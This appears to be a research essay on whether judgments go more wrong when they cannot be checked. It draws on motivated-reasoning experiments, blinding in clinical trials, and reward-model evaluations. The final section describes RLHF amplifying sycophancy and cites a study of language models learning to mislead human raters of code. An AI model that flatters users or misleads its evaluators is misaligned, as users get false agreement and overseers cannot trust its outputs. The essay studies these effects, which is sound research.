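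Wanting the rule to be false made these students reason better, because they looked for a counterexample. The bias arises because people test unwelcome claims properly but accept other claims with less scrutiny. A developer who investigates every bad safety result but accepts the good ones could end up with a biased picture even if each investigation were sound. This pattern may be less consistent outside the laboratory. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* describes a similar card task run around the 2012 US presidential election, where the effects depended on the combination of people's ideology, the predicted winner, and whether they did the task before or after the vote.

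*Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,411 American participants, that used a much milder motive. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a fake personality test that supposedly placed them on Team Spain or Team Greece. The researchers had actually assigned the teams at random and left some people without one. Participants then judged whether statements were true, including one that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

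The researchers analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from the general readiness to say "true". Here is an invented member of Team Spain:

| | Accepts if true | Accepts if false |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that favour Spain | 70% | 50% |
| Statements that favour Greece | 50% | 30% |

She is equally good at telling true from false in both rows, but she sets a lower bar for statements that favour her team. Hubeny and colleagues found this pattern. Participants were assigned to teams at random, so Team Spain's members had no reason to know more about Spain. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* reports that the effects were small but highly significant. Larger effects were perhaps unlikely with such a weak allegiance. Some participants may only have been playing along with their new team.

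Researchers can randomise evaluators' motives even if they will never learn the truth. Suppose they give some evaluators a reason to want a model to pass and others a reason to want it to fail, and the groups' average safety scores for the same model are 70 and 60. The averages can't both be right, so at least one is off by 5 points or more. But nobody can tell which group is closer to the truth, and both could be too high by 20 points. Comparing groups can't reveal a bias that all of them share, so to find one, researchers need the truth for at least some cases.

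### Hiding the welcome answer and comparing judges

Giving professionals new motives is hard, but researchers can hide which answer would serve the motives they already have. A grader who doesn't know which answers came from her own company's model can't deliberately favour it. The difference between the grades she gives with and without that knowledge shows how much it affects her.

UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* reports on a field study that compared peer review with and without anonymity. Variation between reviewers was "by far the biggest effect", whether or not the process was anonymous. The researchers still recommended anonymous review, and suggested drawing lots among the best submissions because the scores were so noisy. Hiding information removes only the errors which that information causes, and it can also remove good evidence. If one company's models have usually been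 better, a grader who knows this and expects a better answer from them isn't necessarily biased.

Another option is to compare judges who have a stake in the answer with judges who don't. In a second study, Dawson and colleagues had 80 students use the same kind of card task to test stereotypes such as "All women are bad drivers". Among students who belonged to the insulted group, 52 percent chose the right cards, compared with 16 percent of outsiders who tested an insulting stereotype. Pooling the two studies gives roughly the 50 and 15 percent that Herd quotes. This time, students weren't randomly assigned to have a stake, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

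Dawson and colleagues considered whether insiders did better because they were more familiar with the stereotype. In that case they should also have done better on flattering stereotypes, but only 14 percent of insiders solved those, compared with 20 percent of outsiders. This result counts against familiarity, though the comparison included only 24 students. A different kind of knowledge could also explain the insiders' advantage. A woman who drives well already knows of an exception to the rule that all women drive badly, so she may think to check for exceptions without being motivated to reject the rule. Interested and disinterested evaluators of AI systems will usually differ in their knowledge too, since the people who built a system have the largest stake in it and know the most about it.

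Researchers can also check whether one person's choices tend to favor the same outcome. Suppose an evaluator makes 12 decisions that could reasonably go either way, such as whether to count an ambiguous answer as a pass, and 11 of them raise the model's score. If each decision were a fair coin toss, 11 or more would raise the score about once in 300 tries. Such a pattern would suggest bias even if nobody could show that any single decision was wrong.

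But the right decisions may not split evenly. Montgomery and Lee, in *Applying signal detection theory to evaluate bias in expert and novice predictions*, discuss this problem for football, where the best predictions lean towards the home team. If home teams win 60 percent of games and a predictor knows nothing else, she will be right most often by picking the home team every time. The evaluator's 12 decisions may also depend on each other, for instance if she settled on one rule early and applied it throughout. In that case she has effectively made one decision, and it is not surprising for one decision to be in her favor.

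Forecast revisions are a better subject for this test. Someone who can predict that her estimate will fall next month should lower it now, so her revisions should average about zero, even if most are small cuts offset by an occasional large rise. If the average is clearly above or below zero across many unrelated questions, her starting estimates were biased, though possibly for innocent reasons.

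### Telling motives from prior beliefs

Suppose two evaluators read the same worrying test result, and the one who works for the developer remains more confident that the model is safe. Her confidence could come from motivated reasoning or from good grounds she had before she read the result. An observer who knows whom she works for, but not what she believed beforehand, can't tell which. *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (Little, 2025) proves that in this situation every motivated person has an unmotivated counterpart, called a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", who reaches the same conclusions from different prior beliefs.

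A simple case shows how this works. Bayes' rule says that

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say the evidence so far gives even odds that a model is safe, but the first evaluator's wishes triple them to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. A second evaluator has no such wishes, and reached 75 percent from experience with similar models. Then comes a test result that is twice as probable if the model is unsafe. Both evaluators halve their odds to 3 to 2, or 60 percent, and they will go on agreeing after every further result.

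Asking them for their beliefs beforehand wouldn't help, since both would say 75 percent. Little and Nunnari accept that almost no study design could detect a motive that acts only on prior beliefs. They consider it less of a problem in the long run, because people with different motives will see their beliefs converge as they get more information. That is not very reassuring for questions where little information arrives, such as whether a future AI system will stay honest.

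Motives may also affect how people handle new evidence. To detect this, researchers need to know how far the evidence should have moved an unbiased person, and for most real evidence they don't. It can be reasonable to distrust a surprising result because, as *Reasoning about climate change* points out, a source that contradicts much of what someone knows may well be wrong. So if a link between people's politics and their reading of the evidence disappears once researchers control for prior beliefs, the link is not positive evidence of motivated reasoning.

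Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) gets around this problem with a message that should leave everyone's trust unchanged. Participants first give their median guess for some quantity, the number they think is as likely to be too high as too low. They then get a message saying that the true answer is above (or below) this number, and judge whether the message is right. If a participant's median guess for a crime rate is 40, she thinks the rate is equally likely to be above or below 40, so she should consider a "below" message as likely to be right as an "above" message, whatever she believed beforehand. Yet participants tended to trust messages that would move their beliefs in the direction they preferred.

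If people state their medians honestly, differences in prior beliefs can't explain this result. But someone who thinks the crime rate is about 30 and says 40 to seem moderate would have good reason to trust a message that the rate is below 40. The messages are also artificial, since real news rarely consists of only a claim that the truth is higher or lower than the reader thinks.

Celniker and Ditto took a more realistic approach in *Of Preferences and Priors* (2024). They asked people to rate the methods of scientific studies and compared the ratings with a baseline from people who didn't know the results. According to Herd's summary, people rated the methods much lower when the results went against their politics and beliefs, and their preferences had an effect separate from that of their measured prior beliefs.

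This is good evidence that expectations don't explain everything, but it is less decisive than randomly assigning the motive, because people's wishes and expectations usually go together. If a survey measures expectations imprecisely, the part it misses can look like an effect of wishes. Wishes may also have shaped the expectations, in which case controlling for expectations would understate the effect of wishes.

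People can also serve as their own benchmark. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) presented information either as fact or as a hypothetical, on the theory that people have less reason to resist information that may not be true. In Little and Nunnari's summary, people changed their beliefs less when the information was real, particularly if it was unfavourable. An evaluator could do something similar by writing down, before a test, how much each possible result would change her mind.

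Little and Nunnari's own experiments vary the order of information, because an unbiased person should end up with the same belief whatever order they learn the same things in. In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered real ballot propositions. They saw which party's politicians supported each one either before or after reading a reason for or against it. An endorsement from their own party mattered no more when it came first, so there was no sign that it distorted how they read the reason. This was true even though the endorsement affected them more than twice as much as a favourable reason, which might look like motivated reasoning.

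In the second study, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the proposition were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it. The gap was nearly 12 percent among those who knew their side from the start. Order can affect beliefs for other reasons, such as people remembering the first and last things they read, but the contrast between the studies makes motive a likely explanation. If this carries over to alignment research, having to defend a position in public may bias people more than belonging to a camp does.

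These designs could show that motives affect a judgment, but not whether missing feedback makes the effect larger. An experiment by Drobner varies the feedback as well.

| Design | Does it identify bias of any kind? | Does it identify motivated bias in particular? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the truth | Yes, on questions that resolve | No |
| Planting the truth | Yes, in the planted cases | Only if the motive varies as well |
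| Randomising the motive | Only the part that the motive causes | Yes |
| Hiding which answer serves the judge | Only if the hidden information isn't good evidence | Only if nothing but the motive depends on that information |
| Comparing interested and disinterested judges | Suggests it, if the groups know the same things | Suggests it, if they also have the same prior beliefs |
| Checking whether repeated choices lean one way | Only if one knows how the right choices would split | No |
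| Messages above or below the median (Thaler) | Yes, in how people judge the messages | Yes, if people state their medians honestly |
| Measuring beliefs and preferences separately (Celniker and Ditto) | Only by comparison with people who don't know the results | Probably, if the survey measures beliefs well |
| Comparing real and hypothetical facts (Lilley and Wheaton) | Yes, if people's hypothetical answers are sound | Probably |
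| Changing the order of information (Little and Nunnari) | Yes, if order alone changes the final belief | Probably, but not if the motive acts only on prior beliefs |

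## What happens outside AI when feedback is removed or outcomes are hard to check?

Economists have varied whether people expect to learn the truth in laboratory experiments. In medicine, the comparison is looser, between outcomes that are easy to verify, such as death, and outcomes that depend on judgment, such as whether a wound is healing well.

### Learning one's rank, or never learning it

Drobner (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, gave 200 students in Munich an intelligence test with 15 puzzles. He put them in groups of four and asked each student how likely they were to have come first, second, third or last in their group, with a chance to win money for accurate answers. He then told half the students that they would learn their true rank by the end of the session, and the other half that they wouldn't. Next, each student found out whether they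 had scored higher or lower than one randomly chosen member of their group, and estimated the four probabilities again.

Everyone got the same kind of feedback before giving a final answer, and they differed only in whether they expected to see the truth afterwards. So the experiment tests whether people judge better when they expect their answers to be checked. It doesn't test the benefit that Kahneman and Klein's nurses got from seeing the outcomes of many earlier cases.

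Suppose a student thinks all four ranks are equally likely, which gives her an expected rank of 2.5. If she learns that she beat someone, Bayes' rule gives her a 1/2 chance of being first, 1/3 of being second and 1/6 of being third, so her expected rank improves to 1.67. If she learns that someone beat her, it worsens to 3.33. Her estimate should move by 0.83 ranks in either case.

Drobner compared the change each student made with the change Bayes' rule required, and fitted a line for each type of news. A slope of 1 means students moved one rank further for every extra rank of required change, while a slope of 0 means the strength of the news made no difference. The last two columns show the results of applying his fitted lines to the student in the example.

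| | Slope after good news | Slope after bad news | Example student's move after good news | Example student's move after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won't learn their rank | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.60 ranks | 0.38 ranks |
| Will learn their rank | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.54 ranks | 0.58 ranks |

Students who expected to learn their rank responded to good and bad news in much the same way. Students who didn't expect to learn it followed good news fairly closely, but their response to bad news hardly depended on how bad it was.

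They still responded to bad news, moving down by between 0.3 and 0.4 ranks on the fitted line, almost regardless of how large a change the news implied. When the right change was less than about half a rank, they reacted more to bad news than to good. Their final beliefs were close to correct on average. They expected a rank of 2.38, while Bayes' rule implied 2.42, a gap that Drobner couldn't distinguish from zero. The experiment therefore found no clear overall bias in people's final beliefs, even though they handled good and bad news differently.

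The evidence that the two groups differ is also weaker than it looks. The gap between the good-news and bad-news slopes was 0.59 among students who wouldn't learn their rank (p = 0.004) and −0.12 among students who would (p = 0.73). Only the first gap is clearly different from zero, but the hypothesis is that the first is larger than the second. The difference between them is 0.70, and the published standard errors imply a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.05 to 1.46, which just includes zero. Drobner also assigned whole sessions of 20 students to the same condition, so the real uncertainty is larger if the sessions differed in other ways.

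At the end, he asked the students how important the test was for success at university and at work. Among students who wouldn't learn their rank, those who had received good news rated the test as more important than those who had received bad news. He found no clear difference among those who would learn their rank. The importance of a test is more open to interpretation than a rank, which has an exact definition.

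### How fragile the result is

Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reran Drobner's analysis with the original data and code. They reproduced every result and found no coding errors. Controlling for students' age, gender and field of study made little difference to the results.

Batmanov and Grigoryeva then looked for students who had given impossible answers. A student who has just beaten a member of the group can't be last, and one who has just lost to a member can't be first, but 87 of the 200 students gave the impossible rank some probability. Without them, the gap between the slopes among students who wouldn't learn their rank fell from 0.59 to 0.30, with a margin of error of about ±0.64. The effect on the test's rated importance also stopped being statistically significant. They think this shows how much the estimates depend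 on people who may not have understood the task, but they don't consider the original finding refuted, since dropping over 40 percent of the students makes any effect harder to detect.

But some of these students may have understood the task perfectly well. A student who still gives herself a chance of being first after losing to someone may be confused, or she may be reluctant to give up the idea, which is the bias Drobner was looking for. The sample sizes in the reanalysis show how many students gave impossible answers:

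| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Won't learn their rank | 16 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Will learn their rank | 23 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Students who wouldn't learn their rank made the flattering mistake more often than the unflattering one, while students who would learn it made both equally often. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but excluding everyone who made either mistake may remove some of the bias as well as the confusion.

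A later experiment makes this more plausible. Drobner and Sebastian Goerg had 419 participants take an intelligence test and then read an article (Drobner, 2025, *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence*). One version said that such tests predict success in education and work, and the other questioned whether they are valid. People who read that the tests matter gave more weight to good news than to bad, and were more likely to move their beliefs in the wrong direction after bad news. People who read that the tests are dubious gave both kinds of news about equal weight on average. So some errors that look like confusion become more common when people care about the answer.

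### Waiting for the answer

Most judgments in alignment research that get checked at all are checked after a delay. In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2025), participants received hints about their rank on an intelligence task and learned their true rank four weeks later. They gave unfavourable hints less weight than favourable ones, and those who saw the task as relevant to their self-image also showed signs of motivated memory. A check that is certain to arrive may therefore do little to prevent bias if it is a month away, but attributing the bias to the delay requires a comparison with people who find out immediately.

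Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, found a similar asymmetry when people had to wait a week. Participants took an intelligence test and estimated their chances of being in each tenth of the scores, from rank 1 (top) to rank 10 (bottom). They then saw a number drawn from one of two equally likely boxes. One box held the numbers 1 to 10, and the other held only the participant's true rank. A participant who gave herself a 10 percent chance of being in the top tenth and the same chance of being in the bottom tenth should think both boxes equally likely to be the source, whether she sees a "1" or a "10". But participants who saw a 1, 2 or 3 rated the chance that it was their true rank about 10 percentage points higher than participants who saw a worse number did.

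Another group said what they would think if they saw each number, without actually seeing one. They also had to wait a week for their results, but they showed no such asymmetry. The bias appeared only when people received real news that could please or upset them, so delayed feedback alone wasn't enough to cause it. This fits the argument that errors made without feedback lean in a particular direction only if something else pushes them that way.

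People may also become less optimistic as they get closer to learning an outcome. Drobner cites a review by Sweeny and Krizan (2013), who report that voters lower their expectations for their preferred candidate as election day approaches, and a study by Taylor and Shepperd (1998), who found that people were less hopeful about a test for a serious medical condition when they expected the result soon. These findings show that expectations change with timing, but not that they become more accurate, since someone who braces for bad news may go from too hopeful to too gloomy. Voters also see more polls as an election approaches, so they could be lowering their expectations partly because they have learned more.

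### Experiments that find no asymmetry

Drobner got his idea by comparing earlier experiments with conflicting results. In psychology and neuroscience, researchers usually ask people to estimate their chance of a future event, such as a serious illness, then tell them how common it is among similar people and ask for a new estimate. In 14 of the 15 studies he lists, people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. None of these participants could find out during the experiment whether the event would happen to them.

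Economists usually ask people about their performance on a test whose results already exist. Drobner lists nine such studies. Two found that people gave more weight to good news, two found that they gave more weight to bad news, and five found no asymmetry, at least in the short run. Only Coutts (2019) explicitly told people that they would learn the truth by the end of the study, and its participants gave more weight to bad news.

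This pattern fits the hypothesis, but the two fields differ in many other ways. The psychologists don't pay people for accuracy, and people may care more about their risk of cancer than about their score on a set of puzzles. These studies also aren't fully independent, as the neuroscientist Tali Sharot is an author of at least seven of the 15. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because seven of the economists' studies left it unclear whether people would learn the truth, and between them they found all three results.

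Asymmetry seems to be weak when the news is only about money. Kozakiewicz cites Kai Barron (2021) for this and suggests that people enjoy learning about a small financial gain less than learning that they are intelligent. That explanation is reasonable, but one could too easily dismiss every negative result by saying that people didn't care enough. Drobner and Goerg's experiment helps because they changed how much people cared instead of guessing it afterwards.

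Sparse feedback can also be a result of bias. In *Protecting the Ego*, Castagnetti and Schmacker (2020) let people choose which kind of feedback to receive about their intelligence. People chose feedback that made bad news less noticeable, and then adjusted their beliefs less when they received bad news in that form. They didn't discount such news when it was about a random number. If researchers similarly choose tests that are unlikely to embarrass them, poorly checked judgments will be more biased than well-checked ones even if the lack of checks didn't cause all of the bias. An experiment that assigns the feedback can show how much of the bias the lack of checks caused, but a survey of existing judgments can't.

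### Doctors who know which patients got the treatment

In a randomised clinical trial, chance decides which patients get a new treatment, and an assessor is "blinded" if she doesn't know who got it. An unblinded assessor who hopes or expects that the treatment works has little room to bias a count of deaths, but she has more when judging whether a wound has healed or a patient moves more easily. If the hypothesis is right, unblinded assessors will exaggerate benefits more for these subjective outcomes than for objective ones.

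Researchers measure the exaggeration with a ratio of odds ratios. Suppose a trial has 100 treated patients and 100 untreated ones. A blinded assessor judges that 40 of the treated patients and 50 of the untreated patients failed to improve. The odds of failure are 40/60 with treatment and 50/50 without it, so the odds ratio is 0.67. An unblinded assessor agrees about the untreated patients but counts only 30 failures among the treated, which gives an odds ratio of 30/70 divided by 50/50, or 0.43. The ratio of odds ratios is 0.43 divided by 0.67, or 0.64. A ratio below 1 means that the treatment looks better without blinding, and a ratio of 1 means that blinding makes no difference.

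According to *Meta-epidemiology*, Wood and colleagues (2008) compared trials that used blinding with similar trials that didn't, using 1,346 trials from 146 meta-analyses, each of which pools trials on the same question. A ratio below 1 means that the trials without blinding showed larger benefits. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues report in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* that the ratio was 0.75 for subjective outcomes, with a 95 percent interval of 0.61 to 0.93. Over all outcomes it was close to 0.9, so the exaggeration must have been smaller for objective ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But trials without blinding may also have other flaws that could have inflated their results.

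Hróbjartsson and colleagues avoided most of this problem in their 2012 study by collecting 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, nearly always in the same patients. The average ratio was 0.64 (interval 0.43 to 0.96). A later review by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues found a ratio of 0.71 across 66 trials with 9,451 patients.

The unblinded assessors in the 2012 study were too generous to all patients, but more so to those who got the experimental treatment. They recorded 35 percent fewer failures than blinded assessors in that group and 18 percent fewer in the other. In the typical trial, reclassifying about 3 percent of patients would have removed the bias. Where the data allowed a comparison, the two kinds of assessor typically agreed on 78 percent of patients, but such agreement doesn't rule out bias, just as it doesn't with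 a panel of graders.

The bias doesn't always favour the new treatment. In one trial comparing a new pill for an eye infection with an established intravenous version of the same drug, unblinded assessments strongly favoured the older version, perhaps because the assessors trusted the treatment they knew. If Hróbjartsson and colleagues had counted this as the same bias in reverse, the average ratio would have been 0.57. Biases in different directions can offset each other in an average, so the researchers advise against using their figure to correct individual trials.

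The study's evidence that subjectivity makes the bias worse is much weaker. The ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, which is the expected order, but the association could easily be chance (p = 0.27). None of the trials had a clearly objective outcome. The study therefore shows that knowing who got the treatment biases subjective assessments, but not how much smaller the bias would be if the outcomes were easy to check.

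### The large study that found nothing

The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), was meant to give a more precise answer. It compared blinded with unblinded trials in 142 meta-analyses, covering 1,153 trials. Earlier studies had often relied on whether a trial was described as "double blind", a term that people use in different ways. Moustgaard and colleagues instead assessed separately whether the patients, the healthcare providers and the assessors knew who had received the treatment.

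| Who was blinded or not | Outcome | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by the patients | 132 | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Assessed by blinded observers | 95 | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Healthcare providers | Their own decisions, such as readmitting a patient | 173 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Healthcare providers | Assessed by blinded observers or patients | 91 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
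| Assessors | Subjective, judged by the assessors | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

None of these ratios differs clearly from 1. The last row matters most because it concerns people making judgments that are hard to check. Moustgaard and colleagues also split that row's ratio by how subjective the outcomes were, and found 0.94 for low, 1.05 for moderate and 1.10 for high subjectivity. Under the hypothesis, the ratio should fall as subjectivity rises. These figures don't support that, although the intervals are too wide to establish the opposite trend.

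Moustgaard and colleagues say that blinding may matter less than people think, or that their method may have missed its effect. Imprecision would be a good explanation for a missed effect in the patient-reported outcomes, where the interval is wide enough to include Wood and colleagues' 0.75, but a poor one for the assessors, where the interval goes no lower than 0.86.

Another possibility is that the blinded and unblinded trials differed in other ways. The odds of having properly hidden which group the next patient would join were about three times as high in trials that blinded their assessors. But flaws such as failing to hide this usually make treatments look better, so they should have made missing blinding look more harmful. Adjusting for this flaw and several others, one at a time, changed little.

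The researchers may also have misclassified some trials. They often had to infer blinding from published descriptions, and they counted unclear cases as unblinded. Such mistakes push the ratio towards 1. But if the true ratio were 0.64, about a third of the trials in each category would have to be misclassified to raise it to 0.86. That seems like a lot, especially as leaving out the unclear trials didn't change the results much. They also planned an analysis of only trials whose blinding status was certain, but there were too few.

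The difference could instead come from the kinds of trials involved. Of the 21 trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues used, 15 tested surgery or another procedure. Only four of the 397 trials in MetaBLIND's analysis of assessors were classed as surgical, and about half tested drugs. A surgeon who assesses her own patients may have a stronger stake in the result than a doctor handing out one of two pills. Researchers may also use two sets of assessors because somebody already suspects bias.

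Other reviews of blinding give mixed results. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* covers 80 broadly similar studies. Among those that looked at yes-or-no outcomes, five of 15 linked poor blinding to larger effects overall, compared with four of five for subjective outcomes. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found no sign that leaving patients unblinded affects objective outcomes. It found an apparent exaggeration of effects for subjective outcomes, but the interval narrowly included zero. *Quantifying Bias in Randomized Controlled Trials in Child Health* found no notable difference for either kind of outcome. Many of these studies probably draw on the same trials, so their findings shouldn't be treated as independent.

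Comparing two assessments of the same patients is the better way to find out whether knowing the treatment biases an assessor, and the evidence on that question is fairly good. The hypothesis depends on whether the bias grows as outcomes become harder to check, which remains uncertain.

### What this means for the three versions

The laboratory experiments study individuals and the trials all come from medicine, so neither tests the version of the claim that compares whole areas. The closest comparison is between studies in psychology and economics, but these differ in too many other ways to serve as a test.

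The medical evidence gives at best modest support to the version of the claim about judgments within one area. Wood and colleagues' result supports it, Hróbjartsson and colleagues' results support it weakly, and MetaBLIND counts against it. The evidence also reveals little about motives, since an unblinded doctor may overrate a treatment simply because she expects it to work.

Drobner's experiment is the most direct test of the version about motives. It tentatively supports the idea that people handle unwelcome news worse when they don't expect to learn the truth, but the difference between his two groups is uncertain. The other laboratory studies are stronger evidence that motives affect how people read ambiguous news than that missing feedback strengthens the effect. A better test would cross Drobner's two conditions with the two articles he and Goerg used, in a sample several times larger.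 If the version about motives is right, the bias should be largest among people who care about the result and will never find out whether they were right.

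## Are reward models less biased where answers can be checked?

Reward modelling allows a rough comparison, because developers collect the same kind of judgment on questions that have an answer key and questions that don't. A rater sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one, whether the prompt asks for a sum, a historical date or advice about a divorce.

### From choices to scores

Most developers turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe as the standard approach:

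P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a rater will pick A 73 percent of the time. If 90 of 100 raters pick A, training widens the gap from 1 towards ln(90/10), or about 2.2, where the formula predicts 90 percent.

The formula treats each choice as evidence of quality. Suppose two answers are equally good overall, but 60 percent of raters pick the one that goes along with a mistake in the user's question. The reward model learns to score that answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Collecting ten times as many choices would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

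The next stage can make the bias much larger. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train another model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how this affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are false. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(s·r), where r is the reward model's score for that answer and s is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

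If the model in the example endorses the mistake 20 percent of the time before training, the odds are 1 to 4. With s = 5, training multiplies those odds by 1.5 to the power of 5, or about 7.6, raising the rate to 65 percent. A model that started at 1 percent would only reach 7 percent, so the same bias does less damage where a model already knows the answer well. These numbers are invented, but Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the trained model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

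Human judgment also comes in before and after the raters choose. Somebody has to write guidelines that say what "helpful" means. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Stricter guidelines will make raters agree more, but if the guidelines are wrong, the raters will all be wrong in the same way.

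When raters disagree, developers usually train the reward model to predict the majority's choice, and remove or downweight prompts with a lot of disagreement. This reduces noise, but it also removes difficult cases. Some disagreements have no right answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long.

### Mathematics and code

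Code is easy to check, but raters still have to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and earned more for correct decisions, but they were still wrong about 31 percent of the time. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full test set for each problem had about 34.

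Their ratings correlated at 0.63 with each other, but only at 0.49 with whether the programs were correct. If the raters had made independent errors, their ratings should have correlated with each other at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The raters must have made many of the same mistakes, perhaps because they tested the same easy cases. Asking more raters wouldn't have removed those mistakes.

Reward models can also be biased on mathematics. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school problems. Each problem came with a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer of almost 480 words. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

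Length affected how all five reward models scored answers that could be checked. The oldest did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but picked the correct answer much more often when that answer was padded. Several newer models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

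Benchmarks that report results by category seem at first to contradict the hypothesis. In *RewardBench 2*, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. This table shows the scores of the highest-ranked model and the average for the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, some of which are automated judges.

| Category | How the benchmark establishes the right answer | Highest-ranked model | Average of 21 |
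|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | A program tests each answer | 66% | 47% |
| Mathematics | Majority vote, then a manual check | 78% | 72% |
| Factual accuracy | Two language models must agree | 85% | 77% |
| Safety | Rubrics and human review | 97% | 92% |
| Staying on topic | The bad answers are off-topic by design | 98% | 93% |

The models do worst in the category where answers can be checked most clearly. Results on the older benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) are similar. One leading reward model scored 96 percent on safety but only 55 percent on code, where guessing would give 50.

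But these figures measure accuracy, not bias, and the categories differ in difficulty. A program can easily check whether an answer follows the instruction "Answer without the letter u", but this is hard for a model that scores the answer by reading it. Malik and colleagues also avoided safety questions on which users might reasonably disagree, so the benchmark leaves out many of the judgments that are hardest to check.

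The results do show that a reward model can be bad at judging answers that are easy to check. Developers increasingly avoid this problem by replacing the reward model with a program wherever they can. A program that only compares the final answer with the correct one can't favour a longer or more confident explanation. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, and with a learned reward model for tasks that have no such check.

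### Facts a rater could look up

Factual claims are often checkable too, but looking them up takes time, and a confident tone is easier to notice than a factual error. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor confident answers by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers to questions on general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. When the correct answer had this prefix and the wrong one didn't, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the prefix, though the hedged one was more honest.

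Another test measured sycophancy by adding the user's own suggestion to questions that a reward model had answered correctly without any hint. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models scored agreement with it highest 24 to 63 percent of the time. Ignorance can't explain these errors, since the models had already answered the same questions correctly.

Some of it may be confusion rather than flattery, though. The oldest model agreed with 63 percent of wrong suggestions and 60 percent of correct ones, so suggestions of either kind seem to have confused it. A newer model agreed with 58 percent of wrong suggestions and 99.6 percent of correct ones, which looks more like a real preference for agreement.

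Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence biases by finding the pattern of internal activity associated with each and removing it. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because removing the tendency to agree with users who are wrong also made the models less likely to agree with users who are right.

### Helpfulness, tone and ethics

Questions of tone or ethics usually have no correct answer to compare a rating with, but researchers can still test whether raters agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two public datasets: PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where they scored how harmful a request was. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of cases in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms.

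One rater scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and a paraphrase of it 0. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled preference and make one up when asked. They report that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which counts against inattention as an explanation.

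The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing very inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a request harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the errors lean towards permissiveness rather than being only noise.

Strict raters could look reliable just because they are strict, since someone who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points. The consistent raters could also be the biased ones. Nobody knows the correct harm scores, so it is hard to show even which group is wrong.

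This makes it difficult to compare bias on checkable and uncheckable questions directly, and Fein and colleagues say that most of their tests cover only tasks with verifiable answers. One of their measurements covers both. They had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt and calculated how strongly each reward model's scores correlated with length. The average correlation, ignoring its direction, was 0.10 on a set of open-ended instructions and 0.076 on school mathematics. The small difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but some of the 0.10 may not be bias, because a longer answer to an open-ended question can be better.

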